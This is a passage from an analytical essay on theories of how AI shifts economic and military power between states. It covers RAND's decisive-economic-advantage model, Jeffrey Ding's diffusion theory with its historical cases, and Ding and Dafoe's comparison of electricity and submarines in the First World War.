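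This way of thinking already affects policy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn of an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any job a person can, driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises run by the research organisation RAND. Participants who expected AGI to give such an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

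The product cycle is a weaker reason to race. In Kurth's account, the inventing country could expect to stay ahead for ten years or more, while Chinese AI models trail American ones by months. A company can still earn a great deal in a few months, but probably not enough to change the ranking of states.

Earning the profits also conflicts with keeping the lead. In Vernon's account, the inventor made money by exporting, and foreigners learned from the exports what to copy. An AI company that sells access to its model lets rivals train their own models on its answers. If it keeps the model to itself, it protects the lead but gives up revenue and whatever it could have learned from customers.

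### Decisive economic advantage

A short lead would matter much more if it helped the leader pull further ahead. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026) gives the most developed version of this argument. A decisive economic advantage exists when an early lead reinforces itself, so that the gap in productivity and income keeps widening and the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. The leader does not have to conquer anyone or even intend to dominate.

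Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The core of the model is two equations, in which x is the gap in the quality of AI and z is the gap in deployment, meaning how widely each economy uses AI as labour. Both are differences in logarithms, so zero means the two are level. In simplified notation, once any initial head start has ended:

- yearly change in x = p·x + b·z
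- yearly change in z = k·x + q·z

The number p combines imitation with the effect of AI on AI research. If imitation is stronger, p is negative and the quality gap tends to close; at −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If the leader can use its better AI to improve AI faster than the follower can copy it, p is positive. The number q is negative because followers also catch up in deployment. The other two numbers, b and k, link the quality and deployment gaps. A country's gain in AI quality from using AI is measured by b, and k measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

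A lead can become self-reinforcing in three ways:

- **AI research accelerates itself.** Any positive p is enough to make the gap grow.
- **Use and quality reinforce each other.** Even if p is negative, the gap grows when b × k is larger than p × q. If p and q are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. Links of 0.1 each give 0.01 and the gap closes, but links of 0.3 each give 0.09 and it widens.
- **Income buys hardware.** When chips, data centres or electricity limit deployment, the richer country can build more of them. It then uses more AI, learns more and earns more. A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first but can later protect it.

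Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In about a fifth, the two economies converged. In the remaining runs, the income gap widened, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

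These proportions depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew p evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs had a positive p, which builds in the assumption that AI research accelerates itself. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were in that group. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive p therefore ended in extreme dominance, compared with five or six per cent of the others. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for b and k have no empirical basis.

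Lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years hardly changed how often the economies converged across the model's runs, although it made extreme gaps more common. If the feedback is strong enough, a lead of a few months could be decisive, and if it is weak, even a two-year lead will fade. In the model, then, whether the American lead lasts depends more on the value of p than on the lead's initial size.

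### How much AI speeds up AI research

Sytsma's highest value for p starts from a 2025 estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Better software was already doubling what developers could do with a given amount of computing about every six months, and Eth and Davidson thought that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times faster. Sytsma assumes that software progress becomes four times faster, that half of it matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after imitation. These assumptions give a p of about 0.5, at which the gap would double roughly every 17 months.

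Part of this loop is already running. At the end of 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. But the share of work AI does is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did half the work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. To go four times as fast, companies would have to cut the total time by three-quarters, and that total includes the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips.

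The leader's research also has to be faster than its rival's. Sytsma's calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research, but Chinese companies can use AI to do research too. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. If only a twentieth stayed, p would fall to about 0.1 and the gap would take nearly seven years to double. A little more imitation could make p negative.

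### What could stop a lead from lasting

Imitation by rivals is the most obvious obstacle to gaining from being first, and AI research that accelerates itself may make imitation easier or harder. A leader that keeps its best research systems in-house gives rivals less to copy, but if it sells models that are nearly as good, rivals can use them in their own research.

Physical bottlenecks are slower to overcome. A chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre takes 1 to 5.5 years. During that time, a leader with much better software may be unable to use it on a large scale. In Sytsma's model, a rich leader eventually builds enough hardware to overcome the bottleneck. But the model treats hardware as a single quantity that money can buy, so it doesn't capture the harder problem facing a country that depends on foreign chip factories.

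Deployment may be the biggest obstacle, because a better model adds to national income only when people use it. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, which makes each additional AI worker as useful as the last. In a variant where some tasks still need people, adding more AI brings smaller gains and the feedback weakens, but it can still produce lasting dominance. Accidents, misuse and disruption also reduce the return. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* argues that countries good at managing these costs could outperform the winners of the initial race. Sytsma leaves out these costs, as well as alliances and any loss of control over the AI.

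A follower could also try to hold the leader back. Sytsma simulated restrictions on the leader's hardware and learning, starting when its income was already five times the follower's. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where AI research did not accelerate itself, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it did. Acting earlier worked better. But a follower might not know which case it was in, and the leader would have strong reason to retaliate.

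### Who stands to gain

The theory favours the United States, whose companies lead in frontier models and control most of the world's AI computing power. If this lead follows Vernon's cycle, the United States will earn high profits for a time and then have to find the next industry, but the profits could continue if the lead reinforces itself, as in Sytsma's cases.

China can gain by shortening the American monopoly, which its companies are already doing. In Gilpin's history, Germany and the United States rose through new industries as well as by copying British ones. China might likewise do better to dominate an industry that AI makes possible, such as robotics, than to spend everything on matching American models. States with no frontier developers do worst under this theory, because they pay the leader's prices while its monopoly lasts and can catch up only if imitation eventually works.

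## Diffusion theory: spreading a technology through the economy

Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* argues that a country rises by using a general-purpose technology sooner and across more of its economy than its rivals do, even if another country invented it. Leading-sector theory draws on much the same history but offers little to a country that is not first. In Ding's account, the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools through its economy, held off Japan by doing so with computers, and is better placed than China to do so with AI.

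### Why the gains come late

In an interview with The Wire China, Ding divides technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (the first practical use) and diffusion (the spread to a population of users). For a new medicine, innovation may matter most, and the first firm to achieve it benefits most. But most of the value of a general-purpose technology depends on changes elsewhere. Wellisz notes that American industry did not electrify widely until decades after the invention of the electrical generator in 1871. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little. They gained more when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

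A small productivity gain across much of an economy can raise output more than a large gain in one industry. If an industry that makes up 3 per cent of an economy doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 3 per cent. If a technology raises productivity by 10 per cent across half the economy, output rises by 5 per cent. Small differences in growth also compound. If one country's productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year and a rival's by 1 per cent, the first country's productivity rises by about 22 per cent relative to the rival's over 40 years.

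Ding's theory therefore differs from leading-sector theory, with its product cycle of early monopoly and later imitation, on several points that historians can check:

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of impact | Soon after the breakthrough, while the monopoly lasts | Decades later, once many industries have adapted |
| Phase in which a country gets ahead | Innovation | Diffusion |
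| Breadth of growth | A few new industries | Many industries, old and new |
| Institutions that help most | Elite research and close ties among firms in key industries | Broad engineering education and professional bodies |

Diffusion theory and leading-sector theory differ partly in degree, since leading-sector theorists also expect new industries to help older ones. Ding argues that monopoly profits in a few industries are too brief and too narrow to explain why one great power overtakes another.

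### Why Ding singles out engineers

Most industries have to adapt a general-purpose technology before they can use it. The inventor of a better machine tool doesn't know what a bicycle maker needs, so somebody in the bicycle business has to modify it. Doing this across many industries takes a large number of competent engineers, who need knowledge that others have already organized so that they can learn it and carry it from one industry to the next. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the education, training and professional bodies that prepare these engineers and organize that knowledge.

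Ding's example of the kind of person who helps a country spread AI is Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and went on to run an automated warehouse for a logistics company that Alibaba controls. Yuan will probably never publish a breakthrough in AI, but Ding thinks a country's ability to spread AI depends much more on how many people like Yuan it can train than on how many star scientists it has.

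Ding accepts that other factors affect diffusion. Richer countries adopt new technology faster, common technical standards help it spread, and a market with a few dominant firms slows it down. He emphasises skills because every industry needs them, and because he thinks they separated the United States from Japan, when the two countries were more alike on some of the other factors.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who reviewed the book in the 2025 *Asia Policy* roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, wanted a clearer account of which institutions work. Without one, they warned, an analyst can see that a technology spread in a country and conclude that the country's training must have been good. Horowitz's concept of organisational capital has a similar problem. Ding concedes that he does not specify the right configuration of institutions. British mechanics learned at evening lectures and American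 programmers through computer science degrees, but he thinks both kinds of training served to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. Defining institutions by their function makes circular reasoning easy, so the theory is testable only if someone measures the supply of engineers before the outcome is known, as Ding has tried to do for AI.

### The second industrial revolution

The period from about 1870 to 1914 is the hardest test for leading-sector theory and the most useful one for Ding, because the country with the most impressive new science did not become the economic leader. Britain led economically at the start, but Germany and the United States were catching up, and both were strong in the new industries of steel, chemicals and electrical goods.

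Germany had the clearest monopoly. In 1913 it made at least 85 per cent of the world's dyestuffs, the most advanced chemical products of the day, and its universities led the world in chemical research. Yet the United States, which was far from the scientific frontier, succeeded Britain as the economic leader. If dominance of a science-based industry were the way to economic leadership, Germany should have succeeded Britain instead.

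Ding attributes the American rise mainly to machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal and wood. As these tools became more precise, factories could make parts that were nearly identical and therefore interchangeable, so a soldier could repair a musket by replacing the broken part. The method, which contemporaries called the American system of manufactures, spread from firearms to sewing machines and bicycles. According to Ding, American firms adopted machine tools eagerly and in many industries, although American tools were not necessarily the most advanced.

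The number of machine-tool users in the United States rose nearly sixteenfold, from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910, while the population roughly quadrupled. This supports Ding's argument about breadth, because machine tools changed dozens of industries, while a dye monopoly could enrich one. It also supports his argument about timing, because the spread was already under way by the mid-nineteenth century and took two generations, so it could have contributed to American growth throughout the period.

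Electricity also shows that a country can be at the frontier of a technology and still use much less of it than a rival. In 1912 the United States generated more than twice as much electricity per head as Germany, even though German firms such as Siemens were among the great innovators in the field. The comparison is weaker evidence that electricity made the United States rich. Most American factories had yet to electrify when the overtaking happened, so electricity can't explain much of it. Rich countries can also afford more electricity, so some of the causation may run the other way.

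Ding finds a similar divergence within chemistry. German universities dominated chemical research, he told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, but never combined it with engineering to create chemical engineering. That field developed in the United States, where engineers learned to treat distilling, filtering and drying as operations common to many industries, from oil to paper. The United States could then apply basic chemical processes widely without leading in dyes. But much of this came around or after the First World War, too late to explain the American lead in 1914.

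It is harder to prove that technical training caused machine tools to spread. The United States expanded technical education through the land-grant colleges, which the federal government began to support in 1862, and its engineering societies promoted common standards. But Germany also had excellent technical schools, so Ding's argument depends on a fairly fine distinction between the American system, which trained many ordinary mechanical engineers, and the German one, which was stronger at the highest level. The United States also had an enormous domestic market, which made long runs of identical goods profitable and would have encouraged interchangeable parts whatever its colleges taught. The case is strong evidence against a simple version of leading-sector theory, good evidence for diffusion, and only moderate evidence that skill infrastructure was the cause.

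### Britain's rise and Japan's failed challenge

Ding gives cheap iron and mechanics more weight than cotton in explaining Britain's rise to economic leadership between 1760 and 1840. Cheap iron allowed many trades to mechanise, and mechanics spread the practice. Cotton was the obvious leading sector, and its output soared after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, but Wellisz reports Ding's finding that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity and income per head. Ding thinks British growth surged late in the period, which fits his explanation because mechanics' institutes, with their evening lectures, became common only from the 1820s. In a 2025 podcast from the trade policy institute ECIPE, he limited his claim to technology's part in Britain's rise, without ruling out geography, institutions and many other causes.

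Leading-sector theory predicts a change in Japan's case that never came. By the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Yet Japanese businesses adopted computers more slowly than American ones, especially in services, and Japan trained far fewer software engineers. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding 2021), the Oxford thesis behind the book, shows that Japan's catch-up in GDP per head and productivity stalled in the 1990s, just as the gap in computer use was widening. Slow computerisation may explain why Japan fell behind in efficiency, but Japan also suffered a collapse in property and share prices and a long banking crisis in that decade, which may have contributed.

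Ding compares his theory with two other explanations in each case. One is that foreign threats push governments to support new technology. The other, from the varieties of capitalism school, is that free-market economies suit radical innovation, while more coordinated ones, such as Germany and Japan, are better at gradual improvement. This second explanation fits the winners fairly well, since Britain won once and the United States twice, and both had free-market economies. It doesn't explain why the United States overtook Britain, and the difference in engineering education explains that better. With only three cases, it is difficult to separate the effect of skill infrastructure from everything else Britain and the United States had in common.

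### The statistical test

The 2021 thesis relied on case studies. For the book, Ding added a chapter that looks beyond the great powers and compares a larger group of countries. Princeton University Press presents it as a check on how far the theory applies outside the historical cases. Ding tests whether countries with better skill infrastructure in software engineering spread computers more widely, and finds that computers tended to be in wider use where more institutions could train software engineers.

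This tests the first half of the theory, that skills lead to diffusion. The second half, that diffusion changes the ranking of great powers, rests on the three historical cases, because there have been too few such changes for statistics to help much. Ding's theory predicts the association between engineers and computers, but the association alone can't establish that training came first. Rich countries tend to have more of both, and firms that buy computers create demand for engineers.

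### Why Ding expects the United States to lead in AI

Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to build the skill infrastructure AI needs. He made this forecast when many American commentators worried about China's output of AI papers and patents, which he regards as measures of innovation.

Ding's most direct evidence is a count of universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference. The United States had 159 and China had 29. He deliberately set a low bar because he wanted to know how many places could teach ordinary AI engineers, and China's best universities are as good as any. He also sorted the indicators in global science and technology indices into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. China ranked around tenth in the world on innovation, which includes research spending by top firms, but its average rank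 on diffusion, which includes ties between universities and industry, was in the forties. Chinese firms also lagged far behind American ones in using cloud computing and industrial software, which many businesses need before they can make much use of AI.

Conference papers are an odd measure of the capacity to train ordinary engineers. A vocational school like the one Yuan attended would score zero, as would most American community colleges, which Ding considers a promising route into AI work. The count also treats small and huge departments equally. The diffusion rankings may partly reflect China's lower income, as Ding acknowledges when he says firms in its inland provinces have less to spend on software. None of this reverses his conclusion, but the gap of 159 to 29 probably overstates the American advantage.

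China has spread some technologies very fast. Ding cites high-speed rail, where the state was willing to bear the cost, and mobile payments, which met little competition from credit cards. He thinks business technology is harder to spread because each firm has to decide that a cloud subscription or new software will pay for itself. He welcomes China's long move towards letting provinces and cities make technology policy, since the central government finds it hard to keep up with a changing technology. An AI plan written around image recognition, for instance, would have been out of date within a few years. He sees Beijing's recent attempts to choose winners as a step backwards.

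In a 2023 paper, Ding generalises the point. He pairs the American case with that of the Soviet Union after 1945 and argues that assessments of rising powers give too much weight to research and too little to the use of new technology. He therefore says China has a "diffusion deficit".

In April 2025, after models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed observers worldwide, Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that it was too early to say whether China could adopt AI on a large scale. He also told The GW Hatchet not to expect significant productivity gains before 2030. That forecast is unusually easy to check, and a large gain before then would count against the long delay his theory requires.

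Ding's theory leads him to think that Washington worries too much about keeping frontier technology from China and too little about widening its own pool of engineers. But as he told Wang, Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips to run AI models as well as to train them. A shortage caused by export controls could therefore slow the spread of AI through the Chinese economy as well as Chinese research, which would make the controls more useful than Ding's criticism implies.

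### Politics, population and policy

Daniel Drezner found Ding's history persuasive but objected that the theory leaves out politics. A new technology creates losers, who may have enough influence to stop it. Wei and Solingen call such barriers firewalls and cite efforts by Congress and the Trump administration to block renewable energy as an example. A country with all the engineers it needs can still fail to spread a technology because its government opposes it.

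Ding agrees that these questions need more work and suggests one reason the politics is difficult. Broad training gives many people a small benefit, while support for a particular industry gives a few firms a large one, and so a strong reason to lobby for it. He suspects that decentralised systems handle this better. He also says that his theory has to come first, because researchers need it to know which institutions to explain. This is a fair way to divide the work, but it means he does not explain why the United States built better institutions than its rivals, or whether it will keep them.

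Drezner also doubted that the theory is much use to governments, because if shifts in power begin decades before anyone can see them, few politicians will invest in time, and even an excellent foreign policy may be wasted. Ding cited the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chipmaking, as the right kind of long-term investment if the government carries them out in full. He added that leaders can also use a theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He said it was up to leaders to act on his findings.

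David Kang objects to the evidence because he thinks Japan was always too small to catch the United States. Ding answers him using Beckley's measure of power. There is also another reason to doubt that population explains the case, which is that Japan had about half as many people as the United States both while it was catching up and when it stopped. A stable population ratio can limit the total size of Japan's economy relative to that of the United States, but it can't explain why output per head stopped converging in the 1990s.

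Kang explains this better, by arguing that Japan became complacent. Its economy grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. If it had grown by 3 per cent, it would have been almost as large as China's by 2019. Successive governments avoided reforms that Kang considers necessary, and the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023. Ding's reply addresses population but not this argument. The two explanations might be compatible, since a country that resists reform will probably also be slow to reorganise its offices around computers. But if complacency came first, the shortage of software engineers was one of its effects.

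### When AI supplies the skills

Wei and Solingen end their review with a list of questions, one of which could undermine the theory's application to AI. They ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication becomes the main driver of diffusion. Ding discusses the politics of institutions, the comparison with Japan and the theory's value to policymakers in his reply, but he does not answer this question.

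AI might help to spread itself in two ways. First, it is easy to copy, like all software, although a copy is of no use to a furniture maker until someone connects it to the firm's orders, stock and machines. Second, and more importantly, AI might do this connecting work itself, whereas an electric motor could not rewire a factory. An AI agent can already write the software that links a model to a company's records, test it and correct the mistakes. Ding says a country needs its ordinary engineers for these tasks.

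The formula c × T, a state's ability to convert technology multiplied by its technology, can be extended to include engineering done by AI. Suppose that c has a human part, h, which comes mostly from engineers, and a part that AI supplies in proportion to T, so that c = h + aT. The gain is then hT + aT². Suppose also that one country has twice its rival's human skill (h = 2 against 1), but the rival has 20 per cent more AI (T = 1.2 against 1). If AI supplies no engineering (a = 0), the skilled country gains 2 and its rival 1.2. If a = 10, the skilled country gains 12 and its rival 15.6. These invented numbers illustrate how the advantage could pass from the country with more engineers to the country with more AI.

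Early evidence from programming suggests that human skill still mattered a great deal in 2024. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) traced AI-written code to programmers' locations and found that, by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 per cent of new code in the United States, compared with 12 to 24 per cent in Germany, France, India, Russia and China. Less experienced programmers used AI more, but the paper's published version found that it measurably raised output only for senior developers. Across all programmers, the improvement averaged 3.6 per cent, according to *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, a summary from the Austrian university IT:U.

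This finding fits poorly with Ding's emphasis on the average engineer, because the people who gained were the experienced ones. It also raises a problem for training, because senior developers start as junior ones, and firms may stop hiring beginners if AI can do their work. But the data end before agents could do a day's programming on their own, so the pattern may already have changed.

More recent figures show no collapse in demand for programmers. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the United States had about 2.2 million software developers in 2025, a record and 8.5 per cent more than in 2024. In March 2026 employment was still about 4 per cent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft suggests that cheaper software leads organisations to order more of it. For example, if AI halves the labour that a program takes and customers then want three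 times as many programs, total work for programmers rises by half. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in this account, though it also says the full effect on jobs is not yet clear. The total also doesn't separate developers at software companies from those in the hospitals, farms and factories where Ding most wants to find engineers.

Even if AI could do all the engineering, firms would still have to decide to let it. Managers have to hand over records, change people's jobs and accept responsibility for mistakes, and some will refuse for the same reasons battleship admirals resisted the carrier. Running millions of agents also takes chips and electricity. The main limits on adoption might then be computing power, management and law rather than engineering schools. Ding would still be right that wide use matters more than invention, but his main reason for favouring the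 United States would be much weaker, and he would need to compare the two countries on these other limits.

Cheap AI engineering might help most where engineers are scarce. A Chinese manufacturer in an inland province, or a hospital in a country with few programmers, would gain more from it than an American bank with a large technical staff. Researchers could test this by checking whether the places with the fewest engineers begin to adopt AI as quickly as the places with the most. If they do, and income and access to computing have changed little, then skill infrastructure no longer limits diffusion as it did for machine tools and computers.

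## Electricity, submarines and the slow transformation of armed forces

A year before Ding's book on economies appeared, Ding and Dafoe applied similar reasoning to armed forces. They argue that a technology such as electricity changes armed forces over decades, through many small applications and through a more productive economy. They call this process a general-purpose military transformation, and expect armed forces with close ties to a strong civilian industry to gain most from it. If those forces are already the strongest, the technology will reinforce the existing balance of power. Horowitz and Drezner had both suggested that such a technology could narrow the gaps between states.

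### How electricity entered armed forces

In the late nineteenth century, writers on electricity and war mostly expected a new weapon. An electrical journal in 1889 described engines that would give enemy soldiers electric shocks, and in 1911 a magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. These weapons never appeared, and armed forces instead used electricity for searchlights that guarded harbours at night, for firing guns, and above all for telephones and radio.

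The dreadnought, the battleship that Horowitz treats as a military innovation in its own right, combined some of these applications of electricity. Electrical range finders and communications let a crew direct all its heavy guns from one place and hit targets much further away. A single general-purpose technology can therefore contribute to several innovations of the kind Horowitz studies, and few people will foresee which ones. An American ordnance engineer wrote in 1892 that nobody in the Civil War had an imagination "sufficiently elastic" to picture what electricity had since become.

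Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, because electric motors made mass production easier. During the First World War, the American government restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial areas so that arms factories would have enough. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. This part of the argument is plausible, but Ding and Dafoe don't estimate how many of those aircraft the United States owed to electricity rather than to its size and its distance from enemy bombers.

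Both kinds of gain came slowly. American factories took about four decades to electrify on a large scale. Even the armed forces that moved first did not use the most important electrical innovations widely until just before the First World War, and others took until the 1920s and 1930s or later. The US Navy could have begun fitting radios in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt them fully, because senior officers thought orders from shore would weaken their authority aboard ship. Horowitz's theory explains this resistance at least as well as Ding and Dafoe's does.

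### Why civilian industry matters

Ding and Dafoe's main addition is the argument that armed forces depend on the civilian economy for general-purpose technologies. Such a technology has far more civilian customers than military ones, so civilian firms decide how it develops and employ most of the people who understand it. In the early 1910s, the US Army paid a sergeant who worked as an electrician roughly $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills could earn about $100. Even leading armed forces had to rely on volunteer reserves of technicians to keep their electrical equipment working.

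This dependence led the US Army to adopt the type of current that civilian companies supplied to power its coastal forts. Until 1898, all the American armed forces' electrical projects used direct current, which flows in one direction, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. The army therefore had to run separate power systems, which cost more as it electrified more posts. It eventually accepted alternating current so that the forts' systems would be compatible with commercial utilities.

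By this reasoning, an armed force can master one application of electricity without being transformed by it. Russian forces jammed Japanese naval radios in 1904, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat, yet ten years later the Russian army was one of the least electrified among the great powers' armies.

### Comparing electricity with submarines

Ding and Dafoe test the theory by comparing Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. Both were first-rank military powers, but Britain had a much stronger civilian electrical industry. A gap in military electrification would fit the theory, but it would also fit simpler explanations, since Russia was poorer and its officers might have been more conservative.

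Ding and Dafoe therefore compare electricity with the submarine, which arrived in the same period and also disrupted established ways of fighting. The submarine had almost no civilian uses, so it was not a general-purpose technology. If poverty or conservatism explained Russia's weakness in electricity, Russia should have been equally weak in submarines. Submarines also spread much faster than electricity. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet.

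| | Britain | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian electricity | High output per head | Did not reach Britain's 1910 output per head until 1930 |
| Military electrification | Effective radio intelligence and electrical control of naval guns | Few telephones, poor encryption, reliance on imported parts |
| Submarines | Sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic | 18 diesel-electric boats before the war; one class sank 8 vessels in the Baltic in 1916–17 |

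Poor communications contributed to Russia's disastrous defeat at Tannenberg in August 1914, where the Germans captured about 100,000 men. One of the two Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans learned the Russian marching orders. Ding and Dafoe cite a former US Army signals chief and a military historian, who together blame the defeat largely on an "almost total lack of signal communication".

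The Russian armed forces had paid for electrical research, sent people abroad, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Their electric mines were good enough to damage two British ships in the Crimean War, and Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had few other groups of electrical specialists. It had no leading electrical company and bought transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When a later war cut off these imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

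Britain depended on its civilian electricians too, but it had plenty of them. Ding and Dafoe examined the files of more than 8,000 men who appealed against conscription in Middlesex between 1916 and 1918. Among those who argued that their civilian work served the national interest better, far more worked in electrical jobs than in chemicals, steel or submarines. Middlesex was one county on the edge of London, so its mix of employers may have affected this result.

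Russia did much better with submarines. Its best classes were about as good as foreign ones, it launched the first submarine designed to lay mines, and its boats in the Black Sea sank or captured 25 ships. A submarine service needed fairly few people who knew how to run its machinery, and Russia had them.

### How much one case can support

The comparison is well designed. It makes a purely cultural explanation of Russia's failure unlikely, because a state that adopted one disruptive technology quickly cannot simply have been hostile to new ideas. The comparison also weakens any claim that commercial technologies automatically reach every army.

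Comparing electricity with submarines is less good at separating the effect of electricity's general usefulness from the effect of the task's scale. Russia needed a few hundred specialists for 18 submarines, but equipping an army of millions with telephones would have taken a great deal of money and many trained people. A poor state can often manage a small project but fail at a large one, whatever the technology. A better control would be a narrow technology that armies needed in huge quantities, such as artillery shells. Russia ran badly short of shells in 1915, which suggests that general industrial weakness explains part of what Ding and Dafoe attribute to electricity.

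The submarine evidence is also rough. Telephones and sunk ships have no common unit, so nobody can calculate how much larger the gap in electricity was than the gap in submarines. Comparing sinkings in the Baltic makes Russia look better relative to Britain than it should, because Britain had only a small detachment there. Submarines are also an imperfect control because they depended partly on electrical technology. Ding and Dafoe note that Russia relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines.

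Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case and describe their paper as a building block. Its evidence that electricity's effects were delayed and broad is quite strong, because it comes from several countries. Its claim about civilian industry rests mostly on two countries at opposite extremes, and needs cases in between. Japan would be a good one, since its navy used radio effectively against Russia in 1905 although its civilian electrical industry was still young.

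The prediction that the balance of power will become more entrenched is weaker still, because it holds only if the states with the strongest armed forces also have the best civilian industry. In 1914 the United States probably generated more electricity per head than any other great power, but it had a small army. By 1945 it was the strongest military power. Electricity may well have helped it overtake the others, in which case a general-purpose military transformation changed the balance of power. Ding and Dafoe's theory allows for this, so it is better summarized as a claim that civilian industry determines who gains than as a claim that the strong get stronger.

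### The dispute over levelling

Drezner argued in 2019 that "general purpose tech has a greater leveling effect than prestige tech", with prestige tech meaning projects such as space programmes. Private firms develop general-purpose technologies and sell them widely, and the fixed costs are relatively low, so states that are behind can catch up. Horowitz made a similar argument, but only for the first of his two scenarios, in which military systems resemble civilian ones.

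These claims conflict less with Ding and Dafoe's than they first appear to. Drezner compared general-purpose technologies with very expensive state projects, and a submarine was not a project on the scale of a space programme. Russia could have lagged further behind in electricity than in submarines and still found electricity easier to acquire than a technology with enormous fixed costs. And Horowitz said that expensive computing could keep poorer states out.

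The disagreement is about what counts as catching up. If two armies can both download a capable AI model, access to the technology has become more equal. Ding and Dafoe would reply that acquiring a generator did not electrify an army, and that the army with more engineers will find more uses for the same model. Both views could be right if access evens out within months while fighting power diverges over decades.

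Researchers could test which view is right by choosing perhaps 20 military uses of AI, from scheduling repairs to translating intercepted messages, and recording when each armed force began to use them routinely. If the levelling view is right, followers should adopt most of them within a few years of the leader, even where the civilian AI industry is weak. If Ding and Dafoe are right, followers may match the leader in a few prominent uses but fall further behind in the total number adopted, and the size of the gap should depend on the civilian supply of AI engineers. The study would have to account for military spending, because rich states can afford more of everything.

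Rich states that buy nearly all their AI from abroad would be an especially informative test. If their armed forces performed as well as those of states with large AI industries, imports could replace a domestic industry, and Ding and Dafoe would be wrong on their most important point. Russia's experience suggests repeating the comparison once a war or an embargo has cut off the imports.

### The estimate of the 2050s

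Ding and Dafoe criticise earlier forecasts, including one by Horowitz, that AI would substantially change military power within 10 to 20 years. They argue that the forecasters confuse rapid progress in a technology with its rapid adoption. The breakthroughs behind current AI came in the early 2010s, so if AI follows the timetable of electricity, with a delay of about four decades, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

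The estimated date for AI's transformation of armed forces depends heavily on which part of electricity's history is used for comparison. Counting from about 1880, the first armed forces to electrify widely took around 35 years, which for AI would mean the late 2040s. But Ding and Dafoe also date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, about 60 years after 1880, which for AI would mean the 2070s. They cite evidence that economic gains have come sooner with each successive general-purpose technology, which suggests an earlier date. They also warn that AI differs from electricity in important respects, including the autonomy of some systems. The estimate is therefore best read as several decades if AI behaves like electricity, and only data on adoption can show whether it is holding.

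The theory's practical advice depends less on timing. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to affect militaries most through communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and less through autonomous weapons. They recommend that governments train many competent AI engineers and connect them to the armed forces. That connection now depends on a few companies, which can refuse to work with the armed forces.

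### Google and the limits of a strong industry

AI companies and their employees have sometimes cared a great deal about how armed forces use their technology, whereas a power company that sold electricity to a coastal fort had little reason to care which guns it helped to aim.

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. Maven continued with other contractors, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. Horowitz had considered Maven easy for armed forces to accept, but the resistance came from the supplier, which adoption-capacity theory does not measure.

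Most AI companies, however, are open to working with the military. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed people who make business decisions at such companies. They generally regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer and were put off mainly by its slow and rigid contracting. Contracting is therefore probably a bigger obstacle for the typical firm than objections of principle. But only a few companies make the most capable models, so a refusal by one of them can matter more than the willingness of many small firms.

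### Competence against control

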